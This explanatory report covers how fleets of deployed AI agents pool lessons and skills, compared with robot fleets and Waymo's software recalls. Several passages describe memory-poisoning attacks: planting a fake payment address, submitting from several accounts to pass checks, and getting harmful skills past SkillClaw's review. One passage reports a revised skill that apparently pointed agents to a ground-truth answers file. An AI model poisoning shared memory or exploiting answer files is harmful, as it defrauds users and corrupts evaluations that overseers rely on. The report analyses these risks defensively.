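# Pooled experience across fleets of deployed AI agents

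## What it means for deployed agents to pool their experience

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software or refunding a customer. Companies that deploy agents usually run many copies of the same agent at once, each for a different user. Pooling experience means letting those copies record what they learn in a shared store and read from it, so that each can prepare for problems the others have already met. Companies and university groups have been building such stores since about 2024. A shared store spreads mistakes as fast as discoveries, so its designers have to decide how quickly a lesson should spread and what checks it should pass along the way.

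### Fixed models and changeable text

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model receives an observation (a request, a file, the reply from a web service), reasons about it and takes an action, which produces the next observation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in its developer documentation as the model together with its standing instructions, tools and skills. A developer sets this up once, and each new task opens a session, which the documentation calls "a running agent instance." An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own user, task and history. A fleet is all the instances that draw on the same store of experience.

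By default, deployed instances of a model don't learn from each other or pass anything on to later instances. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. The model doesn't retain it because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, usually stay fixed after release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that operators seldom change the weights because training needs expensive infrastructure, it can erase abilities the model already had, and every new version must be evaluated and safety-tested again. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) adds that updating the weights after every experience would take impractical amounts of computation and time.

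Text in an external store offers a way around this. A model's behavior depends on both its weights and its context, the text it is given, and an operator can change the context without changing the weights. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a shared memory system called Spark, tested this approach on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, keeping the weights the same throughout. Their baseline agent could already search about 700 policy documents. When the agent also kept notes on past attempts, knowing only whether each had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Each task appeared four times, so the notes were unusually likely to be relevant.

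A person can read, correct or delete a lesson stored in a pool of text, which nobody can readily do with a lesson that retraining has spread across billions of weights. Text also takes full effect as soon as an agent reads it. Yamanaka and colleagues compare this to learning with a learning rate close to 1, because a single experience can decide the next action, however untypical that experience was. They would prefer agents to draw statistical conclusions from many experiences before acting on any.

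### Trajectories, lessons, skills and scope

Pooled experience is built from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one task, including the request, the agent's actions, the results and the outcome. Anthropic's hosted service routinely keeps most of this. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as a log of every model call, tool call and result that a developer can use to reconstruct the whole run.

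A lesson is a short instruction, distilled from such a record, for a later agent to do or avoid something. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had a model write one to three lessons after each benchmark task, which produced 290 lessons from 147 trajectories. A skill is longer. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a main document of instructions, supporting resources such as templates or scripts, and conditions that determine when an agent should use it. For example, "Check the reply before confirming a payment" is a lesson, while a full procedure for taking, verifying and refunding payments, with a script attached, is a skill.

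The pool is the shared store of lessons and skills, and its scope is who may write a lesson and where that lesson applies. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, sort scopes by the trust between contributors. A private memory belongs to one agent, an organizational memory to a team inside a single trusted domain, and a community memory to agents whose owners may have no reason to trust each other. They also suggest pooling observations of services that many agents use, which transfer well because they hold for any agent that calls the service, whereas an agent's notes on its own work often transfer poorly.

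The early prototypes were modest. *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024), first posted as Memory Sharing, let agents that wrote poems, riddles and plans add a question-and-answer pair to a common pool whenever a model scored it above a threshold. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) filled its store from logs of benchmark tasks, with no live users involved. With that store, GPT-4.1's score on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, rose from 55.15% to 61.21%.

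### The life of one lesson

Suppose that a fleet of shopping agents uses a payment service that reports errors in an unusual way. By the usual convention, described in the payments company Stripe's reference page *Errors*, a reply with a code in the 200s means the request succeeded, and one in the 400s means it failed, for instance because the bank declined the card. This service returns 200 every time and puts the real result in the body of the reply, in a field named "error." The field is empty if the payment went through and otherwise holds a reason such as "card declined." An agent instance that relies on the convention sees the 200 and confirms the order even when the payment failed.

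The trajectory records all of this but still looks like a success. The failure becomes apparent only when information about the outcome comes from elsewhere, perhaps from a bookkeeper who finds the payment missing the next day. For this reason, Jayaram and colleagues label each trajectory by an external evaluator's verdict and never by the model's own account. Their own test software once suppressed an error code returned by a model provider, and every task failed while the log still looked plausible.

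In the next step, distillation, a model reads the trajectory and its outcome and writes a lesson such as "This service returns 200 even when a payment fails. Do not confirm an order on the code alone." The lesson doesn't include a remedy because the agent has not tried one. In Tablan and colleagues' system, if an agent fails and nobody supplies the correct answer, it may record what to avoid but may not assert a right action that it cannot verify. The agent also saves nothing to the store until the task is over, which keeps out confident mistakes made halfway through.

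The lesson must then pass an admission check before it enters the pool. Spark has separate filters for malicious and low-value content, and it merges restatements of a known lesson into the existing entry. Merging matters because, as Jayaram and colleagues observe, five tasks may run into the same quirk and produce five versions of the same note, which then crowd out everything else in a search. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the model that maintains the pool can add, replace or remove entries, but it may remove one only if new evidence proves it wrong or unsafe. All these checks examine text, whereas sending the payment service a test request would give better evidence that the lesson is true. However, a test request takes more work and may not be possible without moving real money.

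A lesson can be available to every instance connected to the pool as soon as it is added. An operator can slow this down by narrowing the scope, asking a person to approve each change, or releasing changes in stages, starting with a small part of the fleet. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns that no single agent could see. The developer chooses whether the process updates the memory automatically or waits for human review.

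An agent may not read a lesson even if it is in the pool. Some systems put the whole pool into the context, and others retrieve only the entries that look relevant. Jayaram and colleagues merged near-duplicate lessons into "guidelines" and tested both approaches on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated everyday apps. DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong model, completed 89.3% of tasks with all 191 of its guidelines, up from 79.8%, but had to process 78% more text per task. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and to 55.4% with a selection of about 29. A large pool can therefore need a good search, at least for weaker models, and the search can miss relevant lessons. A task that begins as "book me a hotel" may not resemble a payment problem until the last step. Spark tries to address this by storing each lesson with the question that a future agent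 would ask in the middle of a task.

An agent that has retrieved the lesson can still run its own check before acting, since the payment service may have adopted normal error codes last week. In such cases, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* gives the current user's instructions and the tools' actual output precedence over anything from the pool. The check is easy in the payment example because the agent only has to read the service's reply.

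The last stage is retraction, which means removing or correcting a lesson after it has spread. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists tracing a memory to its writer and invalidating stale memories among the requirements that arise once agents share a store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* provides an audit log that links each memory to an agent and a session, and a way to restore earlier versions. Such records are easy to lose. An early version of the merging step that Jayaram and colleagues built at IBM silently dropped the count of lessons supporting each guideline, along with a second label that another team had been relying on. Even when the records survive, merging makes retraction harder, because deleting the original note on the payment service doesn't change a broader guideline that has already incorporated it.

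### How fast a discovery travels, and how fast a mistake

The case for pooling is that a fleet encounters a rare fault sooner than a single agent does. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of tasks, and *N* agents that share what they find each do *r* tasks a day, the average wait until one of them encounters it is 1/(*p* × *r* × *N*) days. Suppose declined cards at the payment service affect 1 task in 1,000. An agent doing 20 tasks a day waits 50 days on average to encounter the fault, with about a 37% chance of waiting longer than that. A fleet of 1,000 such agents does 20,000 tasks a day and encounters the fault about 20 times a day, or once every 72 minutes on average if the work is spread evenly around the clock.

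When agents keep only private notes, each must confirm a bad order before it learns, which adds up to 1,000 failures across the fleet. If they pool their notes, the only failures are the first one and those that occur before the lesson is shared. Checking a lesson for an hour before admitting it to the pool adds less than one failure on average, and checking it for a full day adds about 20.

Yamanaka and colleagues at the storage maker Kioxia tested pooling in a small experiment with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Ten agents that shared their trajectories and rules reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. The total was 500 questions either way, so sharing meant each agent had to attempt a tenth as many questions, but it did not make each question more instructive. All ten agents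 faced the same kind of question. The gain should be smaller in a fleet whose users want very different things, because fewer of one agent's discoveries will help the others.

The same multiplication applies to a wrong lesson. Suppose the distilling model had added the untested remedy: "If the reply contains the word 'error,' the payment failed, so send it again." Every reply from this service contains the word, because it is the name of the field. An agent that follows the lesson charges the customer at least twice for each payment that went through. The lesson reaches 20,000 tasks in a day if every task in the fleet retrieves it, or 1,000 if only one task in twenty involves a payment. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly separate units fail together.

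The two lessons spread at the same speed, but the good one helps only when the fault occurs, while the bad one can do harm whenever an agent retrieves it. We can roughly estimate when a delay for checking is worthwhile by assuming that a day of checking would catch the error, that a bad lesson would otherwise run for a day before anyone noticed, that every task retrieves it, and that all failures are equally serious. Holding back a good lesson then allows 20 failures and holding back a bad one prevents 20,000, so the delay reduces failures overall if more than about 1 lesson in 1,000 is bad. For a fault that strikes 1 task in 10, holding back a good lesson allows 2,000 failures, and the delay is worthwhile only if more than about 1 lesson in 11 is bad. Lessons about rare faults can therefore wait for a careful check far more easily than lessons about common ones. If the check catches no errors,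 however, the wait delays useful lessons without stopping bad ones.

The double-charging rule is a flawed lesson, one that is wrong or misapplied without anyone intending harm. Jayaram and colleagues report a real example. Many of their agent's tasks had independently produced the advice to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service sent 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. It had passed the same task without any lessons, and it passed again after the researchers reworded the guideline by hand. Counting how many trajectories support a lesson would not have exposed the flaw, because they had all produced the same incomplete advice.

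A poisoned lesson is a false one planted on purpose. Yamanaka and colleagues list malicious users as one way misinformation could enter a shared pool. An attacker might, for example, plant a note that a payment service has moved to an address the attacker controls. Honest mistakes tend to cause failed tasks that an operator can investigate, but an attacker can word the note to pass the admission check and submit it from several accounts so that it looks well supported.

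Chard and colleagues conclude from both dangers that a single observation, malicious or accidental, must have a bounded effect. Their system, Cairn, collects numerical ratings of online services, which makes the effect easy to bound. One worst-possible rating moves an unrated service from 0.5 to 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1. A written lesson cannot be averaged this way, because an agent that reads "send it again" either sends the payment again or does not. A pool of text therefore has to limit the damage in other ways, mainly by restricting how many agents receive a new lesson and by having each of them check it against its current task.

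## Robots and cars that learn as a fleet

Robots and driverless cars began to pool experience years before AI agents did. The machines send in records of what happened, engineers or a training program use those records to produce a new version of the software, and every machine receives it as an update. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, must report safety defects to a US regulator, so its public filings show how long a large fleet takes to learn from a mistake.

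### Google's robot arms

Roboticists had suggested pooling robots' experience since at least 2000, and Google later tried it on a large scale. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had 6 to 14 robot arms at a time try to pick household and office objects out of bins over two months. The arms made about 800,000 attempts, which would have taken a single arm 1 to 2.5 years. People only switched the system on and swapped the objects.

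All the attempts trained one neural network. Given a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, it estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. To pick something up, an arm compared many possible movements, started on the most promising one, then took a new image and repeated the process, two to five times a second.

The training depended on knowing which grasps had worked. At first the arm counted a grasp as successful if its fingers had not closed fully, but this test often missed thin objects. The researchers therefore added a second test, in which the arm dropped whatever it was holding and compared pictures of the bin from before and after. Without the second test, the network would have learned to treat many good grasps of thin objects as failures, and the error would have affected every arm.

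The arms started with random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time and made up about half of all attempts. For the rest, the arms used the latest version of the network, which the researchers updated four times with all the data collected so far. Unlike a misleading written lesson, a single misleading attempt had little influence, because the network also had to fit hundreds of thousands of others.

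Levine and colleagues tested the final network on objects it had never seen, giving each arm 30 attempts to empty a bin. The network failed 17.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a hand-designed system. A network trained on only the first eighth of the data failed 47.5% of the time, and one trained on the first half failed 25%. The later attempts were also better and longer than the early ones, so the amount of data wasn't the only thing that changed. The arms varied somewhat, since their cameras sat at slightly different angles and their grippers wore down unevenly. But the researchers didn't compare many arms with one arm that had made the same number of attempts, so the results don't show how much this variety mattered. They still expected the network to do poorly on very different robots, or on shelves, because it had trained only on flat surfaces.

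### Fleets of up to 96 robots

Levine and colleagues hoped that robots doing real work would eventually supply the data, and recent fleets are closer to that. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one control network for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95%. They learned partly from people who stepped in during the work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that needed human demonstrations and corrections only at the start. After that, they learned from their own attempts to fold shirts, assemble stools or pack phones.

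An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene. Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the network learns to imitate their movements. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches every robot's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the network more often on what the robots did at those moments, and the updated network goes back to the fleet.

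With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. One run with all 96 robots lasted less than eight hours, including an hour's lunch break for the operators. The setup still differed considerably from ordinary deployment, because people judged every attempt and put everything back in place afterwards.

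Pooling did not always help. Fleets of eight robots got worse at phone packing and stool assembly, possibly because they had collected too few successes to cover the ways they could fail. With 16 robots, phone packing reached 86.7%, but it reached only 64.2%, well below its starting point, when the researchers switched off the search for relevant successes and trained on all of them equally. Jayaram and colleagues' weaker model also did better with a selection of guidelines than with the whole pool.

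The same paper tests how often a fleet should receive an updated network. The 16-robot fleet did best when the robots received a new version every 500 training steps. The success rate fell to 80% with updates every 1,500 steps and to 75% with updates every 100. With 120 trials per setting, the difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance, but the drop at 100 steps is less likely to be. The paper suggests that very frequent updates leave the robots too little time to gather experience with each version.

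### Two collisions with the same truck

Waymo's first recall involved a flaw that had reached its whole fleet before anyone knew about it. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

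Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to one error. The pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions the whole time, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. The second car ran the same software, so it made the same mistake. This common-mode failure was small but could have been larger, since Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 vehicles, all of them with the defect.

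Waymo began sending out a software fix on December 20, nine days after the collisions, and finished on January 12, 2024. It filed the recall in February, when every car already had the fix. The recall was a public notice of a safety defect and didn't require the cars to go to a workshop.

### When an update causes the fault

The December 2025 recall involved a fault that Waymo itself had introduced. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused the fault before. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software would sometimes treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

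The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. A safety committee approved an unscheduled fix on October 30, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions but counted 12 traffic citations, the last on November 14, when some cars still didn't have the fix. A staged release limits the damage if the new version is bad, but it leaves part of the fleet with the old fault for longer.

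It isn't clear that the fix worked. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the recall. Most of the school-bus incidents happened after the date of the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

Freeway construction has been a similar problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software on all its driverless cars between June 16 and 29.

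Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between October 1 and November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed another recall on November 19 but was still working on the fix the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

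A second recall filed that day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On May 8, a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal, then moved forward after passing traffic hid the officer from view, and collided with another vehicle. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

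Waymo can act much faster when it only has to keep its cars away from a danger. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the company changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on May 6.

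| Fault | Vehicles | First event listed | Software fix complete | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | Dec 11, 2023 | Jan 12, 2024 | 32 |
| School buses | 3,067 | Sep 22, 2025 | Nov 17, 2025 | 56 |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | Apr 11, 2026 | Jun 29, 2026 | 79 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Apr 20, 2026 | Not by May 6, 2026 | – |
| Officers' hand signals | 4,488 | May 8, 2026 | Nov 6, 2026 | 182 |
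| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | Not by Nov 20, 2026 | – |

Waymo's fleet grew about tenfold between the first recall and the last, which should make rare faults easier to find. But the fixes did not get faster, and a software flaw now affects about ten times as many cars. This comparison covers only faults that led to recalls, and Waymo may well fix simpler problems more quickly.

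### What an agent pool keeps and what it drops

Like a fleet of robots or cars, an agent pool collects experience from many units and returns the result to all of them. It also has the same risk of common-mode failure.

Car fleets and pools of AI agents differ most in what happens between an experience and the resulting update. At Waymo, engineers look for the cause of an incident, change the software and test it. A committee can then approve an early release, which goes out in stages. This process takes weeks or months. A simple agent pool can turn one task into a lesson for every instance within minutes. Systems that revise a shared skill library overnight, such as SkillClaw and FederatedSkill, fall in between, and some operators have a person approve each change.

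In Phoenix, if the first car had quickly shared a note such as "keep well back from the tow truck on this road," the second car might have avoided the pickup. No one would have needed to understand the prediction error first. But a model writing a lesson from that one collision could also have misidentified the cause. It might, for example, have advised cars to change lanes whenever they see a tow truck, which could cause new accidents across the fleet.

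Waymo's response to the flooded road suggests a way to separate the two kinds of lesson. A lesson to stop, avoid something or ask a person can often go out quickly, while a lesson to do something new should wait for testing. In the payment example from the previous section, "do not confirm an order on the code alone" is the first kind and "send it again" is the second. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Waymo's cars stopped making freeway trips, and an attacker could plant a false warning to keep agents away from an honest supplier.

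A pool also makes it harder to test everything together. The school-bus fault came from a new prediction method combined with an older feature that had not caused this trouble before. Waymo missed the problem even though it had one complete version of the software to test. Agents that retrieve different lessons for each task have no single version to test, so two lessons may each pass an admission check and still cause trouble when an agent reads both.

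For the same reason, it is harder to work out which agents a bad lesson affected. Waymo knew which software each of its cars was running, so it could trace the school-bus fault to every car running a version released between August 20 and November 5. To do the same, the operator of an agent pool would need a record of which lessons each instance had read and when. But removing a bad lesson from a pool can take seconds, whereas Waymo needed 12 days to install the school-bus fix.

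Outsiders can also see what a car does. NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident, and it later questioned the fix because incidents continued. If an agent charges a customer twice, the customer may be the only outsider who notices, and cannot tell whether thousands of other agents have learned the same lesson.

The slower process is not necessarily reliable. Waymo spent weeks on its fixes for school buses and construction zones, and similar incidents followed both. Waymo's monitoring after an update could be a more useful example for agent pools. The company keeps counting incidents to see whether the problem has gone away. A pool could similarly compare how often a task fails before and after agents start using a new lesson, and withdraw the lesson if the failures continue.

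## SkillClaw and FederatedSkill: revising a skill library from many users' work

SkillClaw, which Alibaba researchers published in April 2026, tests updates before they go out, whereas Waymo's engineers count incidents afterward to see whether an update worked. Each night SkillClaw tests revised skills against the current ones, and the next morning every agent receives the versions that did better. FederatedSkill, which followed in June, keeps the records of users' work on their own machines and maintains a separate skill library for each user.

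Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, start from a problem with agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run programs and use online services. Users can install ready-made skills from public collections, including SkillsMP, which Zhou and colleagues list as having more than 700,000 skills. But an installed skill usually stays the same, even after an agent finds through trial and error that one of its steps is wrong.

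### From a day's sessions to a revised skill

SkillClaw uploads the full trajectory of every session to shared storage, because most faults in a skill are procedural and may not show in the final answer. In one example, a user asked the agent to go through recent Slack messages and list everything that needed doing. The agent tried to reach the message service on the wrong port and found the right one by trial and error. It also read every message in full. Neither problem showed in the finished list.

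A model then summarizes each session, and the system notes which skills the agent used, whether any tool returned an error and roughly how well the session went. It groups together all sessions that used a given skill. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group, which may reveal a procedure worth adding as a new skill.

Ma and colleagues call this grouping a "natural ablation." In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Here the variation comes from users' ordinary work instead of a planned experiment. Suppose ten people use the same Slack skill, and it works for seven and fails for three. Comparing the sessions can show what the three failures have in common, whereas a single user would rarely produce enough cases to tell a general fault from a quirk of one computer. The term is a little loose,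 because an ablation changes the part under study, while here the skill stays the same and everything around it changes. The comparison can therefore show where a skill fails, but not whether the agents would have done better without it. Some sessions may also fail just because their tasks were harder.

An agent called the evolver reads each group along with the current skill. It can refine the skill, create a new one or skip the group. It uses successful sessions to identify which parts of the skill to leave alone and failed ones to identify which parts to fix. Its instructions are to prefer small edits and to skip when in doubt. It must also decide whether the skill caused the failure. If the skill already gives the correct port and the agent ignored it, the skill should stay as it is. In the Slack example, the evolver added the correct port and told agents to scan message previews before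 opening anything in full. It also saves the old version with a note on the sessions behind the change, which would help an operator undo a bad edit. However, one of the software's operating modes doesn't keep this history from one round to the next.

At night, SkillClaw picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions and runs them with both the old and the new version of the skill, on machines their owners have left idle. A model compares whether the agent completed the tasks and how reliably it worked with each version. If the new version did better, it goes into the shared library and reaches all agents the next day. Otherwise the system stores the new version and the agents continue with the old one.

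This kind of test suits benchmark tasks, which can restart from a clean copy of the computer. Many real tasks, such as payments, can't be reset this way, so an operator would have to build simulated accounts or leave those tasks out of the test. These are often the tasks where a bad skill would do the most damage.

### Six days with eight simulated users

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days. The users' tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 tasks in six categories. Each task takes an agent 15 to 50 steps. Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max ran the agents, wrote the revisions and judged them. The published results cover four of the six categories, leaving out productivity and coding.

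| Category | Score on day 1 | Score on day 2 | Score on day 6 | Nights with new skill text | Nights when it was good enough to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 30.00% | 34.55% | 5 | 1 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 6 | 1 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | 5 | 3 |

All four scores rose by between 6 and 12 percentage points. The benchmark averages ten tasks per category, so if all tasks count equally, each gain is about what one task would add by going from complete failure to full marks. Ma and colleagues didn't run a comparison in which the skills stayed the same, or one in which each user's agent revised its own skills alone, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from pooling.

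Across the four categories and six nights, the evolver proposed new skill text 19 times, and 6 of those proposals passed the nightly test. Four passed on the first night, one in each category. The other two, on the second and third nights, both extended a skill for safety tasks. All nine proposals from the fourth night on failed. The early edits may have fixed the easiest faults, or eight users may not have generated enough new evidence after that. The rejected edits weren't necessarily harmful, since the test rejected any edit that did no better than the current version, but without it all 13 would have gone to every user.

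The accepted edits were simple. The new skill for search tasks was to check that a file exists before reading it, and the one for creative tasks was to check that the working folder and its contents were in place. The safety skill covered how to save changes to a file when the agent can't log in to Git, a program for tracking versions of code. More ambitious proposals, such as a single procedure for turning documents and videos into posters and web pages, failed the test several nights in a row.

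A smaller test on three custom tasks supports the same conclusion. After one round of revision, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked the right location or format for the file. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more reasoning, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Shared skills seem to help most when agents lack a fact about their tools or computer.

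### Whether the deployed library can get worse

Ma and colleagues argue that since only improvements pass the nightly test, "the deployed skill pool does not degrade over time." This would follow if the test always identified improvements correctly and the next day's tasks resembled the ones in the test. Their results give reasons to doubt the first condition.

The search score rose from 30.00% to 34.55% on day 4, and the safety score rose from 24% to 32% on day 5. Both increases came after nights when the evolver had produced no new skill text and the system had only retested the same library. Ma and colleagues credit the search gains to a series of improvements that led from checking files to better planning, but the planning skill appeared two nights after the increase, and the system rejected it after testing. The three accepted edits to the safety skills left the reported safety score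 at 24%.

An agent's results vary from one attempt to the next, even when nothing has changed. The daily scores appear to carry forward the best result so far, so they can't fall, and repeated testing alone will tend to push them up. If a category's score varied around its true average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of six results would be about 6 points too high on average. Ma and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied, so it is hard to tell how much of the gains in the table is real. Running each version many times and comparing the averages would make this clearer, but every run costs money.

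Another weakness is that the evolver writes an edit after seeing the day's failures, and SkillClaw then tests the edit on tasks from the same day. An edit that fits those tasks too closely can pass and still cause problems on other tasks, much like Jayaram and colleagues' guideline about pages of results. SkillClaw could instead test each edit on tasks from users whose sessions the evolver had not seen, as the researchers with the 96 robots measured success on two robots that had contributed no data.

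Because Qwen3-Max fills every role, one misunderstanding can also affect the whole process. If the model takes a "200" reply as proof that a payment went through, it may make the mistake as an agent, write it into the skill and then approve the skill. A judge that sees only good results can also reward a shortcut. In one image-recognition task, a revised skill taught the agent to look around nearby folders, where it found a file called "gt_boxes.json." In that field, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth," meaning the correct answers. Ma and colleagues don't say what was in the file, but if it held the answers, the skill would have shown every agent where to find them.

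A library can also get worse without any edits if a service changes and makes a skill outdated. The evolver can correct the skill only after enough sessions have failed.

None of the eight users was hostile. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers who supplied a tenth of the sessions could usually get harmful behavior written into a SkillClaw skill when the check before release was off. Turning the check on might not prevent this, because a skill can leak a password and still complete its task.

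The check is off by default in the code that Alibaba's team released. According to the documentation for *SkillClaw*, published under the team's GitHub account, AMAP-ML, the standard setup sends revised skills straight to the shared library. An operator can require users' computers to test the skills first, but the example settings require only one approval. The claim that the library won't degrade depends on this check, so it doesn't apply to groups that keep the default settings.

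### Sending edits instead of trajectories

SkillClaw's server receives complete sessions, which may include private messages or a company's accounts. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by borrowing from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes to the model. Each FederatedSkill participant, or client, sends in changes to its skill library.

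After a task, a client-side model reads a shortened trajectory, the current library and the result, and writes an edit. The edit lists files to add, replace or delete, with a sentence explaining why, and includes the task's score. The model is instructed to leave out ID numbers, specific values and anything else that applies only to that task.

A second model, on the server, collects the edits. It keeps a table of which kinds of task each client can handle and notes on each client's strengths and weaknesses. In one run, it recorded that Qwen3.6-Plus worked well with short numbered steps but poorly with the longer instructions that suited the other two models. The server's model then revises the clients' libraries one at a time. It can copy another client's edit, adapt it to the receiving client or leave it out, and it logs the source and reason for each change.

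Yang and colleagues tested how much private information the edits revealed by identifying 1,123 sensitive details in a sample of trajectories. About 5% of them appeared in the edits sent to the server, compared with 52% in ordinary summaries of the same trajectories. Only 0.09% appeared in the updates that the server sent back to the clients. The researchers also added invented personal details to some trajectories, including names and an ID number in the format of a US social security number, and none appeared in an edit. Sending edits is therefore much safer than sending trajectories or ordinary summaries, but some sensitive details still reach the server. A company with confidential data would want someone to read the edits before they are sent, which is possible because they are plain text.

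The extra privacy makes bad edits harder to catch. The server can't compare an edit with the session behind it, so it relies on the score the client reports. It also sends out the revised libraries without testing them on any tasks. Yang and colleagues assume that all clients are honest. Federated learning has methods for limiting the influence of dishonest participants, but those methods combine numbers rather than written instructions.

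### What three clients gained from sharing

Yang and colleagues tested FederatedSkill on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families. Most are office tasks, such as comparing records in different formats or filling in document templates. Each family has eight or nine tasks that get gradually harder. The clients started with empty libraries and revised them after every task. As a baseline, each client also worked through the tasks learning only from its own experience. The SkillClaw test had no such baseline.

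Every test had three clients in one of three settings. In the first, all three used the same model, GLM-5, and the same harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. In the second, they used three different models with the same harness, Claude Code. In the third, each model had its own harness.

| Setting | Model | Success rate alone | Success rate with sharing | Gain in percentage points |
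|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same harness | GLM-5 (average of three clients) | 37.4% | 45.8% | 8.4 |
| Different models, same harness | Qwen3.6-Plus | 36.75% | 43.37% | 6.6 |
| | GLM-5 | 37.35% | 43.37% | 6.0 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 36.14% | 40.96% | 4.8 |
| Different models, different harnesses | Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.78% | 48.80% | 3.0 |
| | GLM-5 | 37.35% | 43.37% | 6.0 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.55% | 43.98% | 5.4 |

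Sharing helped modestly in all three settings. When the clients had different models and the same harness, each completed 8 to 11 more of the 166 tasks than it had alone. The gain was largest for the three identical clients, which is encouraging for companies that run many copies of one agent. But all the clients worked on the same families of tasks, which favors sharing, as it did in Yamanaka and colleagues' experiment. The scores may also be somewhat inflated. An appendix refers to "the run that supplied the best performing cell," which suggests that the researchers ran some tests more than once and reported the best result.

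The paper's headline gain of up to 44.4% in success rate is in percentage points and comes from one model on one family of tasks. Kimi K2.5 completed four of nine factory-planning tasks (44.4%) alone and eight of nine (88.9%) with sharing. This was the best of 60 results in the setting with different harnesses (three clients on 20 task families). Of the others, 20 also improved, 31 stayed the same and 8 got worse, each by a single task.

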